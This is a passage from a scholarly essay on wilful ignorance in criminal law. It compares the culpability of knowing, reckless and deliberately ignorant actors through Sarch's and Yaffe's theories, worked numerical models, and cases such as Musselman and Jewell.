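That comparison is a better test than any guess about mental effort, because it measures the defendant's lack of curiosity against his own habits. The defendant may still have an innocent explanation. Tantchev's explanation was that he bore the liability himself in his trucking business but expected his customers to bear it here.

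The court relied more on duty in August 2026. LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026) reports that an Illinois chiropractor billed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, for pain-relief devices stuck to patients' ears, using a code for surgically implanted ones. Medicare paid her practice about $6,500 for each device, which cost her $500 or less. Six employees separately questioned the code. She asked only the manufacturer and a consultant who worked for it, although she had been warned that vendors were unreliable on billing. The judges held that she had a heightened obligation to investigate because she owned the business and oversaw its billing, and that asking an obviously unreliable source while ignoring better ones could count as avoidance.

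A duty to ask shows that she should have asked, but the same would be true of a negligent owner. Her case goes beyond negligence because her own staff raised the doubts with her, and she once asked the manufacturer whether she was "committing fraud". A court that relied on the duty without such evidence of suspicion would punish people for not being curious enough.

### What follows for blame

Ed cannot say both that he chose not to look and that the question never crossed his mind. He could avoid finding out only because he already suspected, and that suspicion also makes him reckless. If it were impossible to avoid knowing what one suspects, the law would have to class Ed, wrongly, with either Bill or Dan.

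Choosing ignorance is not necessarily wrong in itself. Burke meets Lynch's conditions for wilful ignorance, yet Lynch grants that Burke may be entitled to stay away from the doctor. Burke's choice puts only himself at risk. If he suspected he had an infectious disease and kept working in a nursery, he would be avoiding the truth in the same way, but he would deserve serious blame because he was prepared to let the children catch it.

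Lynch's point about intention also does not show that Ed is as culpable as Bill. It compares Ed with a courier who has fooled himself, and shows at most that Ed is more culpable than that courier. Bill knows that he is carrying drugs and carries them anyway, so he has not chosen to be ignorant of anything.

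## The argument that refusing to look shows the same disregard as knowing

Whether Ed is as culpable as Bill depends on what makes either of them culpable. Sarch holds the popular view that insufficient regard for other people's legally protected interests makes a person culpable. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two other criminal law theorists, call insufficient concern "the essence of culpability". Sarch (2017), in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, treats criminal culpability as a simplified version of moral blame. Only the attitudes that a person's conduct reveals count towards it, so a courier who despises drug users but turns down the job has done nothing culpable.

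The theory explains why Bill is more culpable than Carol. Because Bill is practically certain, his trip shows that he puts his fee above the people the drugs will harm, whereas someone who cared a fair amount about those people might still run Carol's risk. This is the reasoning behind the Comparative Confidence Principle. Alexander and Ferzan accept much the same principle, and the legal scholar Robin Charlow thinks criminal law reflects it too.

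By that principle, Ed can be as culpable as Bill only if his refusal to open the case shows extra disregard, and some refusals show none. Simons cites Sarch's example of a landlord who suspects that his tenant is making drugs but would endanger himself and his family by investigating. The landlord's refusal comes from fear and is not evidence of how much he cares about other people. If he keeps renting out the house, he is less culpable than a landlord who is certain about the drugs, so the unrestricted thesis fails.

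*Review of Criminally Ignorant* points out that Sarch takes knowledge to add to a person's blame, and therefore looks for something about the ignorant person that adds as much. It suggests that the problem could be framed in other ways. One could ask instead why ignorance usually reduces blame, and whether Ed's ignorance should. But Carol is ignorant too, and nobody proposes to treat her as if she knew. Any reason for treating Ed more harshly than Carol would have to come from his refusal to look, so it still matters what that refusal reveals about him.

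### What he would have done if he had known

One answer is that Ed's uncertainty made no difference to him. If he had opened the case and seen the drugs, he would have shut it again and set off. Simons lists this counterfactual test among the rationales for treating wilful blindness like knowledge. He cites a 1998 article in which Alan Michaels proposed recognising a further mental state called "acceptance". A person accepts a harm in this sense if he risks causing it and would have done the same had he been certain of it.

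The test gives a plausible result for some people who would have stopped had they known. Sarch describes Patty, who suspects that her son's crate contains something illegal. She helps him move it but does not look inside because she fears damaging their relationship. She would have refused to help if she had been sure. Few people would think her as culpable as a mother who knew what was inside and helped anyway.

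The result is harder to accept for Jeff, another of Sarch's characters, who could not bring himself to commit the crime with full knowledge. Suppose Ed is like him. Ed wants the fee, but he knows that if he saw the drugs he would lose his nerve and hand the case back, so he keeps it locked. According to the test, he is less culpable than Bill because he would have stopped if he had seen the drugs. But he kept the case locked so that he would not stop, and his scruples do not help the people who use the drugs.

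The test also condemns people for things they have not done. In an earlier article, Simons called appeals to this kind of culpability "highly problematic". His example was Deborah, who is driving carefully and within the speed limit but is so callous that she would carry on even if she thought the risks to others were much higher. She has a bad character, but she is not driving recklessly.

Carol presents a similar difficulty. If she would have carried the suitcase even if she had been certain it contained drugs, the test treats her as Bill's equal, although she never refused to check. Her willingness to do so may well show what sort of person she is, but her actual conduct does not reveal it. On this test, Ed's refusal to look would also matter only as evidence of what he would have done, whereas a defender of the equal-culpability thesis needs the refusal itself to show disregard.

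### Yaffe's model

Gideon Yaffe (2018), in *The Point of Mens Rea*, argues that a person who does not inquire can show the same disregard for others as one who acts with knowledge. To judge this, he asks how much weight someone must be giving to other people's interests, compared with his own, for his choice to make sense to him.

That weight, *w*, is 0 for a person who does not care about others at all and 1 for a person who cares about them as much as about himself. A person is culpable if his conduct shows that his *w* is too low. Yaffe uses *w* to cover a person's failure to see harm to others as a reason to hold back, to give that reason enough weight, or to respond to it as he should. "Harm" here covers any violation of a legally protected interest, so importing marijuana counts even if nobody is hurt.

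We infer *w* from a person's conduct by assuming that he is rational and has the best attitude that his conduct reasonably allows. Yaffe calls the second assumption lenity. Because of it, the model gives the highest *w* consistent with what he did, and his real *w* may be lower.

Let *B* be the courier's gain and *H* the harm to others if the case contains drugs. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that it does (a number here, not the inculpatory fact itself), and *c* the cost to him of checking. Suppose that *B* is 1,000, *H* is 5,000 and *p* is 0.4 for anyone who is unsure, and that a case without drugs harms nobody.

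Bill knows that there are drugs. He gains 1,000 and does 5,000 of harm to others, and *w* is the weight he gives a unit of that harm relative to a unit of loss to himself. Going ahead makes sense only if 1,000 − 5,000*w* is at least zero, so even on the most generous interpretation of what he did, his *w* is at most 0.2. In general, it is at most *B/H*, his gain divided by the harm.

Suppose that Carol also puts the chance of drugs at 0.4, but cannot open the case. The harm she expects is 0.4 × 5,000, or 2,000. Going ahead makes sense to her if 1,000 − 2,000*w* is at least zero, so her *w* could be as high as 0.5. In general, the highest possible *w* is *B/(pH)*. Carol may care as little as Bill does, but her conduct does not prove it. This is how the model produces the usual ranking of knowledge above recklessness.

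Ed is as unsure as Carol, but he loses nothing by opening the case, so he can look and travel only if it is clean. That plan is worth 600 to him, because it gives him a 0.6 chance of earning the 1,000 fee and harms nobody. Setting off without looking is worth 1,000 − 2,000*w* to him, as it was to Carol. He would choose that only if 1,000 − 2,000*w* is at least 600, so his *w* must be at most 0.2, the same limit as Bill's.

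The general calculation shows why the two come out equal. Ed prefers not to look only if

*B* − *wpH* ≥ (1 − *p*)*B*.

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*B* from both sides and adding *wpH* gives *pB* ≥ *wpH*. The *p* cancels, leaving *w* ≤ *B/H*. Ed's two plans differ only if the case contains drugs, since he earns the fee either way if it is clean. If there are drugs, not looking gets him the fee and does the harm, while looking loses the fee and prevents the harm. By choosing not to look, he accepts the same exchange as Bill. Ed thinks the case may be clean, but that does not change how much harm he is prepared to do for his fee.

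### The courier who would have stopped

The calculation assumes that Ed would give up the trip if he found drugs. If he would travel anyway, he is willing to make Bill's exchange knowingly, so his *w* is at most 0.2 and no calculation about checking is needed.

Yaffe's central case is someone who leaves the question alone because the answer might stop him. This is odd if his values are steady. Anyone who would hand the case back rather than do 5,000 of harm for 1,000 must have a *w* of at least 0.2. If his *w* is above 0.2, he should welcome a free look, which could only save him from an exchange he thinks is bad. So, leaving aside an exact tie at 0.2, a rational person with steady values who refuses a free look would also have gone ahead with knowledge. For such people, the model and the counterfactual test give the same result, and refusing to look is evidence of what they would have done.

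The model and the test give different results for the Ed who resembles Jeff. He gives other people little weight while he is planning the trip, but expects to give them more if he sees the drugs. Yaffe's calculation uses the weight he acts on when he leaves the case shut. A supporter of the counterfactual test could object that his scruples are just as much a part of him, and that lenity should let us credit him with them. That seems too generous, since Ed foresaw the scruples and made sure they would never affect what he did.

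### Checks that cost something

Checking usually costs something. If opening the case would cost Ed 200, looking first is worth only 400 to him, and setting off without looking makes sense if 1,000 − 2,000*w* is at least 400. His *w* could then be as high as 0.3. In general, the limit on *w* is *B/H* + *c/(pH)*, where *c* is the cost of checking.

The limit on Ed's *w* rises with the cost of the check until it reaches 0.5, Carol's figure, at a cost of 600. It goes no higher, because Ed could stay at home, and by travelling he shows that he prefers running the risk to earning nothing. So his *w* is never more than *B/(pH)*, however expensive the check.

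| What the courier does | Highest *w* his conduct allows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Carries drugs knowingly | *B/H* | 0.2 |
| Skips a free check | *B/H* | 0.2 |
| Skips a check costing 200 | *B/H* + *c/(pH)* | 0.3 |
| Cannot check | *B/(pH)* | 0.5 |

The landlord who would endanger his family by investigating is in effect in the last row. The burden of investigating can be something other than expense or danger. Yaffe thinks his model also explains why people who do not inquire because they have an obligation not to are less culpable than people who know.

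When the check is free, *p* makes no difference, so a courier who thought there was one chance in a thousand of drugs and would not glance into the case would show as little regard for others as Bill. This may seem absurd, but a very small cost of looking removes most of the absurdity. If looking costs 20 and the chance of drugs is 0.4, the highest *w* consistent with refusing to look is 0.21, barely above Bill's. At a chance of 0.04 it is 0.3, and at 0.004 it is 1.2, which is consistent with caring about others more than about oneself. Under the model, people therefore need not follow up every remote possibility, but there is no fixed level of suspicion at which they must start.

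A check can also be wrong. Yaffe finds that false alarms matter but missed detections do not. Suppose a free test wrongly indicates drugs in one clean case out of ten. Testing first now gives Ed a 0.54 chance of the fee instead of 0.6, and the highest *w* consistent with skipping the test rises to 0.23. He has a slightly better reason to skip it, because testing might lose him a fee he could have earned without harming anyone.

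If the test instead misses the drugs one time in ten when they are present, the figure stays at 0.2. When the test misses them, Ed travels and does the harm, as he would have without testing. The test makes a difference only when it finds the drugs, and then he faces Bill's choice again.

By this reasoning, the cost of the full investigation counts in favour of CarCo's chief executive, but it does not help justify his order never to mention the subject again, because that order saved him almost nothing. He would have a better argument if he could show that his advisers were likely to have raised false alarms and stopped the company from selling lawful cars. The possibility that they might have missed the emissions fraud would not help him.

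### Sarch's replies

In a 2018 reply to Yaffe, Sarch accepts the proof for free checks but denies that it extends to costly ones, since skipping a costly check is consistent with a higher *w* than acting knowingly. Yaffe had anticipated this with an example in which a check costs $5, the chance of harm is 0.1 and the harm would be $1,000. Yaffe divided $5 by $1,000 × 0.1 and got five cents. He said nobody would think a knowing wrongdoer less culpable for acting partly to save five cents. Sarch answers that even a small cost makes the person slightly less culpable according to Yaffe's own equation.

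Sarch is right about this, and the difference is larger than Yaffe's example suggests. The result of the division is 0.05, or five cents per dollar of harm, which comes to $50 on harm of $1,000. Skipping the $5 check therefore shows the same regard for others as knowingly doing the harm for an extra $50. Likewise, a courier who skips a check costing 200 shows the same regard as a knowing courier who earns 1,500 instead of 1,000. Sarch calls this a technical problem, because in practice many people who skip a cheap check are about as culpable as people who know. But the model sets no threshold for how close the two must be, so a court that relied on it would have to set one.

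His second objection is that the model makes culpability depend on motive. Under the model, someone who burns down a building for $2,000, knowing that a person is inside, is less culpable than someone who does it for $1,000, because the higher fee is consistent with a higher *w*. Criminal law generally ignores motives of this kind when deciding guilt, though judges may consider them in sentencing. This is a serious objection to the model as a general account of criminal culpability, but a much weaker objection to the comparison between Ed and Bill, who have the same fee.

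Sarch considers repairing the model by counting only the reasons that the law recognises. The law does not count a fee for arson as a reason, so *B* would be zero. But then *w* would have to be below zero, as though the arsonist would have paid to kill someone. If the law instead counts the fee at a thousandth of its value, *w* can stay above zero, but doubling the fee still doubles the upper limit on *w*. Sarch leaves the problem unsolved.

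His repair works better for the cost of checking. If Ed refuses to look because a courier who knows would face a heavier sentence, the original model counts his fear as a cost and makes him seem less culpable than he would without it. A court could reasonably give that cost no weight. Setting *c* to zero avoids the problems that setting *B* to zero causes, and it brings Ed's limit back to 0.2.

The third objection concerns self-defence. Suppose an attacker is about to break your leg and you can stop him only by killing him. If his death counts as 500 units of harm and your broken leg as 300, killing him shows that your *w* is at most 0.6, which makes you look culpable even though the law permits you to defend yourself. Sarch suggests leaving out the attacker's death because the law permits it, but he finds that the limit on *w* is then 300 divided by zero, which is undefined.

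The division is unnecessary, however. If the attacker's death counts for nothing, stopping him makes sense whatever your *w* is. Your conduct therefore puts no limit on *w* and shows no disregard, which is the right result. Self-defence shows that Yaffe's original model needs a way to exclude permitted harms, but not that excluding them makes the mathematics fail.

Sarch's last objection concerns how deliberate ignorance comes to be as culpable as knowledge. On Sarch's own account, as the reviewer in *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant* (2020) summarises it, the blame for failing to inquire and the blame for the reckless act together equal the blame for acting knowingly. Some critics doubt that blame can be added in this way, and Yaffe seems to avoid the problem. Sarch replies that Yaffe probably relies on addition too, since refusing to look does not make Ed as culpable as Bill until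 Ed sets off with the case.

Ed's blame need not be the sum of his blame for refusing to look and his blame for carrying the case, even though he must do both. Yaffe compares one whole plan with another and infers a single weight from Ed's preference between them. He also holds that the result does not depend on any duty to inquire, whereas Sarch's account relies on one. The model requires Ed to have the trip in mind when he leaves the case shut. If he had an unrelated reason for refusing to look, and decided to carry the case only after losing the chance to open it, his refusal would not show that he preferred the fee to preventing the harm.

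### The right knowing person to compare him with

The comparison between Ed and Bill keeps the fee and the harm the same. The result changes if a court asks only whether a defendant is as culpable as *some* person who could be guilty of the knowing offence. Sarch rejects that version of the thesis because it would let an accountant's slight laziness substitute for knowledge of his client's fraud, and in the model this happens easily.

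A courier might knowingly carry the same drugs to avoid a loss of 3,000 that a creditor has threatened. The threat is not serious enough to give him a legal defence, so a jury could properly convict him of the knowing offence. His *w* could be as high as 3,000/5,000, or 0.6, while the limit for Carol, who could not check, is 0.5. She would therefore be more culpable than he is, and her recklessness could substitute for knowledge. Most other reckless couriers could be convicted of the knowing offence on the same reasoning, and the law would lose its distinction between recklessness and knowledge.

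It is also unclear how a court would identify the least culpable knowing offender. Sarch doubts that particular crimes have a minimum level of culpability. For any guilty courier under pressure, one can usually imagine another under slightly more who still has no defence.

Carol's limit is 0.5, while a courier with the same fee who knows about the drugs has a limit of 0.2, so she is merely reckless. Ed, whose check is free, has the same limit as his knowing counterpart, 0.2. If the check costs 200, Ed's limit is 0.3 and his counterpart's is still 0.2, because a courier who already knows has no checking cost to avoid. Unless the law has a reason to disregard that cost, Ed is then less culpable than Bill and more culpable than Carol.

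## Blame for the earlier decision not to inquire

The philosopher Holly Smith set out the problem of blame for self-caused ignorance in a 1983 article, "Culpable Ignorance". She considered people who do something that leaves them ignorant (a "benighting act") and later, because of that ignorance, do something wrong (an "unwitting wrongful act"). *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) adapts one of Smith's cases. Anne, a lifeguard, slips out of a training session for a ten-minute smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She misses the special procedure for resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a drowning baby from a pool and performs the adult procedure. The baby dies, but would have lived if she had used the infant procedure.

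Nobody in this debate doubts that Anne deserves blame for leaving the session, but philosophers disagree about whether she also deserves blame for failing to save the baby. Those Goodrich calls liberals, including Smith, think she does not. Conservatives think she is fully to blame, and moderates think she is to blame to some degree. Anyone who blames her for the later failure because of the earlier choice relies on what philosophers call tracing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, we trace responsibility when a person did not meet some condition for blame at the time of the act but met it at a suitable earlier time.

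### Does the earlier fault carry over?

On Smith's theory, a person is culpable for an act only if it was objectively wrong, he had a reprehensible set of desires and aversions, and those desires and aversions produced the act. Anne's rescue attempt does not meet these conditions, because it came from her wish to save the child. Smith accepts that Anne's motives were bad on the day of the training, but says of any culpably ignorant person that this "does not show that he now has faulty motives".

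A moderate might reply that the earlier bad motive carries through the chain of causes to the later act. Goodrich, himself a moderate, thinks this only restates the intuition that liberals reject, and leaves open why some past motives should count and others should not. Philip Robichaud and Jan Willem Wieland propose that blame carries over only if the earlier choice showed too little concern for the very thing that makes the later act wrong. Anne meets this condition because she risked missing information that could save a life. She would not meet it if her instructor had thrown her out for insulting him, since an insult shows no lack of concern for swimmers. Goodrich accepts this limit but points out that it does not explain why blame ever carries over.

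In his own explanation, a wrong act is enough to give other people a reason to blame you, but a good motive can remove that reason by excusing you. A man who presses his friend's doorbell, unaware that it now sets off a bomb thousands of miles away, has an excuse that leaves no reason to blame him. Anne's wish to save the baby would excuse her in the same way if her mistaken belief about the procedure had not come from her earlier disregard for the people she might have to rescue. Her motive for leaving the session weakens her excuse, but it does not itself make her culpable for the death.

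Goodrich expresses this as a formula, in which the blame a person deserves equals the strength of the reason to blame him multiplied by one minus the share of his excuse that survives. If three-quarters of Anne's excuse survives, she deserves a quarter of the blame she would deserve without one. A liberal would say that all of her excuse survives, and a conservative would say that none of it does. Goodrich suggests that the share she loses depends on how much blame she deserved for leaving the session. She would therefore lose less of her excuse if she had thought the chance of missing something vital was one in a thousand than if she had thought it was one in two.

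This gives moderates a consistent position, but Goodrich does not claim that liberals must accept it. It is also a poor fit for offences that require knowledge. In his theory, a wrong act counts against a person until he produces an excuse, whereas a prosecutor must prove knowledge as part of the crime. A courier who did not know what he was carrying does not need an excuse, so a poor excuse is not grounds for convicting him.

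### Why Ed's case seldom needs tracing

Criminal courts normally look for the guilty act and the guilty state of mind at the same moment. Child describes the exceptions as rules about prior fault. One covers a person who misses a risk because he got himself drunk. Under the Model Penal Code, he counts as reckless if he would have noticed the risk when sober. Another covers a person who provokes an attack so that he can use force and call it self-defence. Child classes the doctrine of wilful ignorance as a rule of the same kind.

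The drunk man no longer notices the risk when he does the harm, and Anne is trying to help when she makes her mistake. Ed, however, still suspects drugs while he carries the suitcase, and he carries it anyway for the fee. He is therefore reckless during the trip, and he is culpable even on Smith's theory, which requires a bad motive at the time of the act. His earlier refusal to open the case affects only how culpable he is, in particular whether he is more culpable than Carol.

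Suppose Ed drives a delivery van, and in January a colleague hints that one regular customer may be sending drugs. Ed changes the subject to avoid hearing more, and for some weeks he is uneasy whenever he carries that customer's cases. Nothing happens and the unease wears off. By June the possibility no longer crosses his mind, and that month he delivers a case full of drugs.

Ed was reckless on the January trips, and a court could hold him liable for any that involved drugs. On the June trip he is like Dan, who never thought about drugs, and only tracing could make him more than negligent. Robichaud and Wieland's limit would allow tracing here, because when Ed silenced his colleague he showed too little concern for the same people whom the June delivery harms. A moderate would blame him to some degree for that delivery, but an offence that requires at least recklessness at the time of the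 act would not cover him.

Jurors would first have to decide whether Ed's suspicion had gone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes beliefs that a person is thinking about from those he would call to mind in the right circumstances. If Ed would have said in June, "Oh, that customer, I've always wondered about him," the suspicion was only dormant. Whether dormant awareness is enough for blame is disputed.

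Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, Neil Levy and Gideon Rosen, would make blame for the June trip even harder to justify. They hold that a person who acts in ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance, which requires an earlier act that he consciously believed to be wrong. If he did the earlier act in ignorance too, blame for it depends on a still earlier one. Zimmerman and Levy conclude that people are to blame much less often than we suppose, and Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that they are. Ed's refusal in January is a promising candidate for such an act, because he saw the risk and chose not to hear about it. But on this view he must also have believed that changing the subject was wrong, which courts do not require.

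### The duty to inquire

Sarch, who developed his account in articles from 2014 onwards and then in *Criminally Ignorant*, blames Ed for breaching a duty as well as for recklessness. Under this duty, anyone who suspects that an act he plans would create a substantial and unjustified risk to legally protected interests must take reasonable steps to find out whether the risk is real. In an example from *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, a person who suspects that the trainers he is about to buy are stolen must find out more about them.

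Sarch sets several limits on this duty. It begins only when someone plans to act, so a person who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs but does not intend to move it may leave it shut. It also does not apply when the risk is justified. His character Laura has to burn down a building to stop a fire from reaching a town, and has little time both to search it and to warn the authorities, so she has no duty to look inside. The duty may, however, include thinking about the evidence one already has. Someone who sees several warning signs and stops himself from putting them together might be wilfully ignorant even if no further evidence was available.

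Brad plans to burn down a building for no good reason. He could keep cancelling his plan until the moment he lights the match, so that he never has time to incur the duty. Sarch argues that the duty would still apply to him throughout, because he would not really have given up his plan, only made it more elaborate, with a good deal of self-deception.

Smith objects to duties to inquire, arguing that we are not obliged to inform ourselves merely because doing so would let us perform a more valuable act later. Keeping a weighty promise is more valuable than keeping a trivial one, but nobody has a duty to make weighty promises in order to keep them. Sarch agrees that the value of the later act is not enough to create a duty, but replies that failing to inquire can itself show insufficient regard for others, while taking the trouble to find out shows them respect.

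Webster (2021), in *How to theorise about the criminal law*, quotes what Sarch calls the restricted equal-culpability thesis, which builds on this duty. The thesis holds that a deliberately ignorant person is at least as culpable as his knowing counterpart if his ignorance involves a "sufficiently culpable breach" of the duty to inquire.

Sarch gives no measure of how culpable a breach has to be. Agule's *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant* offers a useful guide, which is that a case qualifies when the inquiry would have been easy and the law recognises no reason for skipping it. The landlord who would endanger his family by investigating his tenant does not qualify.

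### The manufacturer who skips the study

Sarch's drug manufacturer is harder to place. It suspects that its product harms a few patients but skips a safety study because the delay would deprive many others of a benefit. Some invented numbers help show how close the decision is. Suppose the manufacturer is a single person and the study would take six months, by which time doctors would have noticed any side effect without it. Selling the drug during those months would bring patients 10,000 units of benefit. The manufacturer thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the drug is harmful, in which case it would also do 30,000 units of harm.

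By selling at once, the manufacturer expects to do 12,000 units of harm for 10,000 units of benefit. It should have waited, but the margin is small. Its choice would make sense to someone who weighted harm at most 0.83 times as heavily as benefit (10,000 divided by 12,000). A manufacturer that knew the drug was harmful and sold it anyway would do 30,000 units of harm for the same benefit, which would make sense only at a weight of 0.33 or less. The breach of the duty to inquire is therefore slight, and even when it is added to recklessness, the manufacturer is much less culpable than one that knew.

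Now suppose that the manufacturer could have settled the question in an afternoon, without delaying the drug, by reading the complaints in its own files. If it reads them and sells only if the drug is safe, it can expect 6,000 units of benefit and no harm. Selling without reading them makes sense only if the weight is 0.33 or less, the same threshold as for the manufacturer that knew. Both versions involve the same drug, the same suspicion and the same decision not to find out. The restricted thesis covers the unread complaints but not the skipped study, because only the study would have made patients wait for the drug.

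A manufacturer could cite patients' interests when it was really worried about its sales. Whether that should count against it depends on whether motives matter to culpability. Sarch, unlike some of his critics, thinks motives generally should not matter when a court is deciding guilt.

### Repeated reckless ignorance

A person can also fail to inquire without wanting to stay ignorant. Suppose an accountant hears rumours about a client and passes each one to an overworked trainee, knowing that the trainee will probably never get round to it. He would not mind learning the truth but doesn't make sure that he does. The chapter *Iterated Reckless Ignorance as a Substitute for Knowledge* in Sarch's book distinguishes such reckless breaches of the duty from negligent ones and from wilful ones, in which a person typically intends to preserve his ignorance. The existing doctrine covers only wilful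 breaches.

Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, argues that courts cannot consistently stop there. They let wilful ignorance substitute for knowledge because they consider it equally culpable, so they should do the same for any other ignorance that is equally culpable. He thinks this includes reckless ignorance that is egregious enough and repeated. He proposes an "Iterated Reckless Ignorance Principle" for such cases, thinking particularly of lawyers, accountants and other professionals whose clients commit fraud. According to Agule, Sarch gives weight to repetition because sometimes we can explain why a person keeps committing the same crime only by supposing that he cares even less about his victims than a single offence would suggest.

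He limits the idea, arguing that no form of culpable ignorance can by itself substitute for purpose, the most serious grade of fault. Ed's refusal to open the case may make him as culpable as Bill, but it does not make him as culpable as Ann, who wants the drugs to arrive.

### Objections to the restricted thesis

Kimberly Ferzan and Larry Alexander hold that the typical wilfully ignorant person is only reckless, because he takes a risk he cannot justify. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, agrees but argues that this does not explain why some of these people are more culpable than ordinary reckless people, so his account can add to theirs. In her review, *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, Ferzan praises the book's arguments, especially those about companies, but accepts that other theorists may not agree with every step.

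Webster objects to Sarch's method. Sarch begins with the central features of American federal criminal law and the reasons judges give for them, presumes that both are defensible, and looks for one theory of culpability to justify them. An English scholar who used the same method might reach a different theory. Mark Dsouza argues that in England and Wales wilful ignorance is plausibly only evidence of knowledge, although Child reads the leading English authority as letting it count as knowledge. Sarch defends his method by saying that it is better to start with the law's core features, "given their development through centuries of practical experience". That is a fair reason to trust rules that many legal systems have long shared, but a weaker reason to trust the American version of the wilful ignorance doctrine, since the federal appeals courts disagree about what it requires.

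Webster also questions how Sarch measures disregard. Like Yaffe, Sarch relies on a principle of lenity, which he justifies partly by the power of the state, which should resolve doubts in favour of the accused. Webster replies that if there is a fact about how much disregard an act shows, it cannot depend on how powerful the judge is. Sarch treats criminal culpability as a simplified notion because laws have to be simple and stable enough to guide people. Webster argues that Sarch then cannot rely so heavily on its likeness to moral blame. Agule is more sympathetic and thinks that lenity suits ordinary moral life too, since we blame people for the lies they tell and not for all the lies they might have told.

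Her objection barely weakens the comparison between Ed and Bill, because lenity applies to both. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer from Sarch's theory that Ed deserves as much moral blame as Bill.

In *Criminally Ignorant – an invitation for broader evaluation*, Dsouza (2021) also worries that Sarch conflates the reasons for holding a person culpable with the reasons for letting him off. The manufacturer's case shows why the distinction could matter. On Sarch's account, the benefit to patients makes the manufacturer's breach of duty less serious, so its ignorance may never count as knowledge. A court that kept the two questions apart might first find that the manufacturer had chosen ignorance, and then ask whether the benefit gave it a defence. For that defence to succeed, the benefit would have to be a full justification, and it falls slightly short. Sarch's approach seems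 fairer in such a close case because it gives some weight to a good but insufficient reason.

### Whether Sarch counts one fault twice

Ed's suspicion both creates his duty to inquire and makes his trip reckless. Sarch counts two faults together only if they concern the same legally protected interests, and Ed's failure to inquire and his recklessness show disregard for the same people. One could object that these are a single fault, Ed's indifference to the people who will use the drugs, and that Sarch has counted it twice.

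Sarch can reply that the two choices are separate, since Ed might refuse to open the case and then stay at home, and Carol travels without having refused anything. As Agule explains, Sarch also makes a single judgment about how little a person must care about others to do both things, rather than adding together an amount of blame for each choice. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but Sarch must still explain why doing both shows more disregard than the worse of the two would show alone. His explanation is that Ed missed two opportunities to avoid the harm.

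Agule thinks this proves too much. He imagines that Jewell had met the stranger in Ensenada, further from the border, and had no way of finding anything hidden in the car. Jewell drives more than 100 kilometres, and several times he thinks the car very probably contains contraband but drives on. He has missed more opportunities than Ed. Agule agrees that the long drive makes Jewell more culpable than a short one would, but finds it excessive to convict him of a knowledge offence when he was never wilfully ignorant. He suspects that the doctrine needs a closer connection between ignorance and knowledge than the number of missed chances provides.

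Yaffe's model suggests a better reason for treating the two drivers differently. Each time Jewell considers turning back, he faces the same choice as Carol, between keeping his whole fee and avoiding a risk of harm. With the figures used for Carol, his conduct remains consistent with giving other people's interests half the weight of his own. Driving on again confirms what he was already prepared to do, but does not show that he cares less than that. Ed turns down a free look inside the case, which would have let him keep the fee if the case was clean and prevent the harm if it was not. Neither Carol nor Jewell had that option. Ed's refusal lowers the upper limit on the weight he gives other people's interests from 0.5 to 0.2, the same as Bill's. On this reasoning, the refusal matters because it rules out a more generous explanation of his trip, and nothing is counted twice.

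The same reasoning limits the principle about repeated recklessness. Passing twelve rumours to the trainee does not show less regard than passing on one, if the rumours are equally vague and equally hard to check. The accountant becomes more culpable if the rumours get more convincing while calling the client's bank remains just as easy.

Child has a different concern about the two faults, which is that a failure to inquire, being an omission, has no natural end and can continue into the act itself. A person who is acting recklessly can often stop and check. If failing to do so breaches the duty, he says, a great deal of ordinary recklessness would become knowledge. He asks whether someone who sets fire to a building, unsure if anyone is inside, would always count as knowing unless he had searched every room. Part of the answer is that a long or dangerous search gives him a reason to skip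 it and makes the breach less serious, though an arsonist's own hurry should not count for much.

Cases where checking is easy are more troublesome for Sarch. A hunter sees a bush move, thinks there is a small chance that it is a person, and fires without lifting the binoculars round his neck. He could easily have checked and had no good reason not to, so under the restricted thesis he looks as culpable as someone who knowingly shoots a person. Most of us would call him reckless, perhaps grossly so. Unlike Ed, he gains nothing if it is a person. He wants a deer, and would gladly have looked if he had stopped to think. Sarch could say that the hunter was hasty and did not deliberately decline to check, so he was never wilfully ignorant. The doctrine then relies on the word "deliberately" to exclude ordinary recklessness, and as Simons observes, courts often fail to settle whether a simple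 failure to inquire is enough.

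## Whether the motive for staying ignorant matters

Unlike the hunter who fires without lifting his binoculars, Ed gains from his ignorance, because if customs officers open the suitcase, he can truthfully say he never saw what was in it. Other people leave a suspicion unchecked out of fear, loyalty or professional duty, and it seems harsh to treat them like Ed. Ignorance is *self-protective* here if a person keeps it to preserve a defence or avoid blame, and *principled* if he keeps it for a reason others could accept, such as professional duty or respect for privacy.

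Besides Ed's, four other cases help compare theories about motive. One is Sarch's landlord, who would put his family in danger by investigating his tenant. Another is Patty, who drove her adult son's sealed crate across town without looking inside, although she suspected it held contraband. They had only recently reconciled after a long estrangement over his trouble with the law. She wanted no part in a crime, but after much agonising she decided that asking to see inside would destroy the trust between them. The police stopped her and found drugs.

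The third is a criminal defence lawyer. The legal scholar David Luban observes in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) that such lawyers rarely ask a client whether he did it. They ask instead what evidence he thinks the police have, whom he has spoken to and who the witnesses are. If the client seems too eager to tell everything, the lawyer cuts him off, saying that time is short and he should answer only what he is asked. The lawyer does this so that he can deny knowing the facts. The last is a pain doctor who suspects that a patient is lying about her pain but prescribes the drugs without checking her story. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman discusses this doctor in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), alongside a lawyer who suspects his client of perjury.

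### A wish to keep a defence

Husak and Callender count a person as deliberately ignorant only if he stays ignorant to protect himself. He must have good reason for his suspicion and "reliable, quick, and ordinary" ways of settling it, and he must leave them unused because he consciously wants to keep a possible defence in case someone catches him. Laziness, stupidity and lack of curiosity are not enough. Even Jones, who will not test his gem on the ruby, qualifies only if he is worried about blame.

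They chose their definition to fit cases like *Jewell*, and they think it would no longer fit those cases if it included people who stay ignorant out of laziness. The motive also helps explain the difference between Ed and Carol. Both are aware of a risk, but Ed has a particular incentive not to learn the facts.

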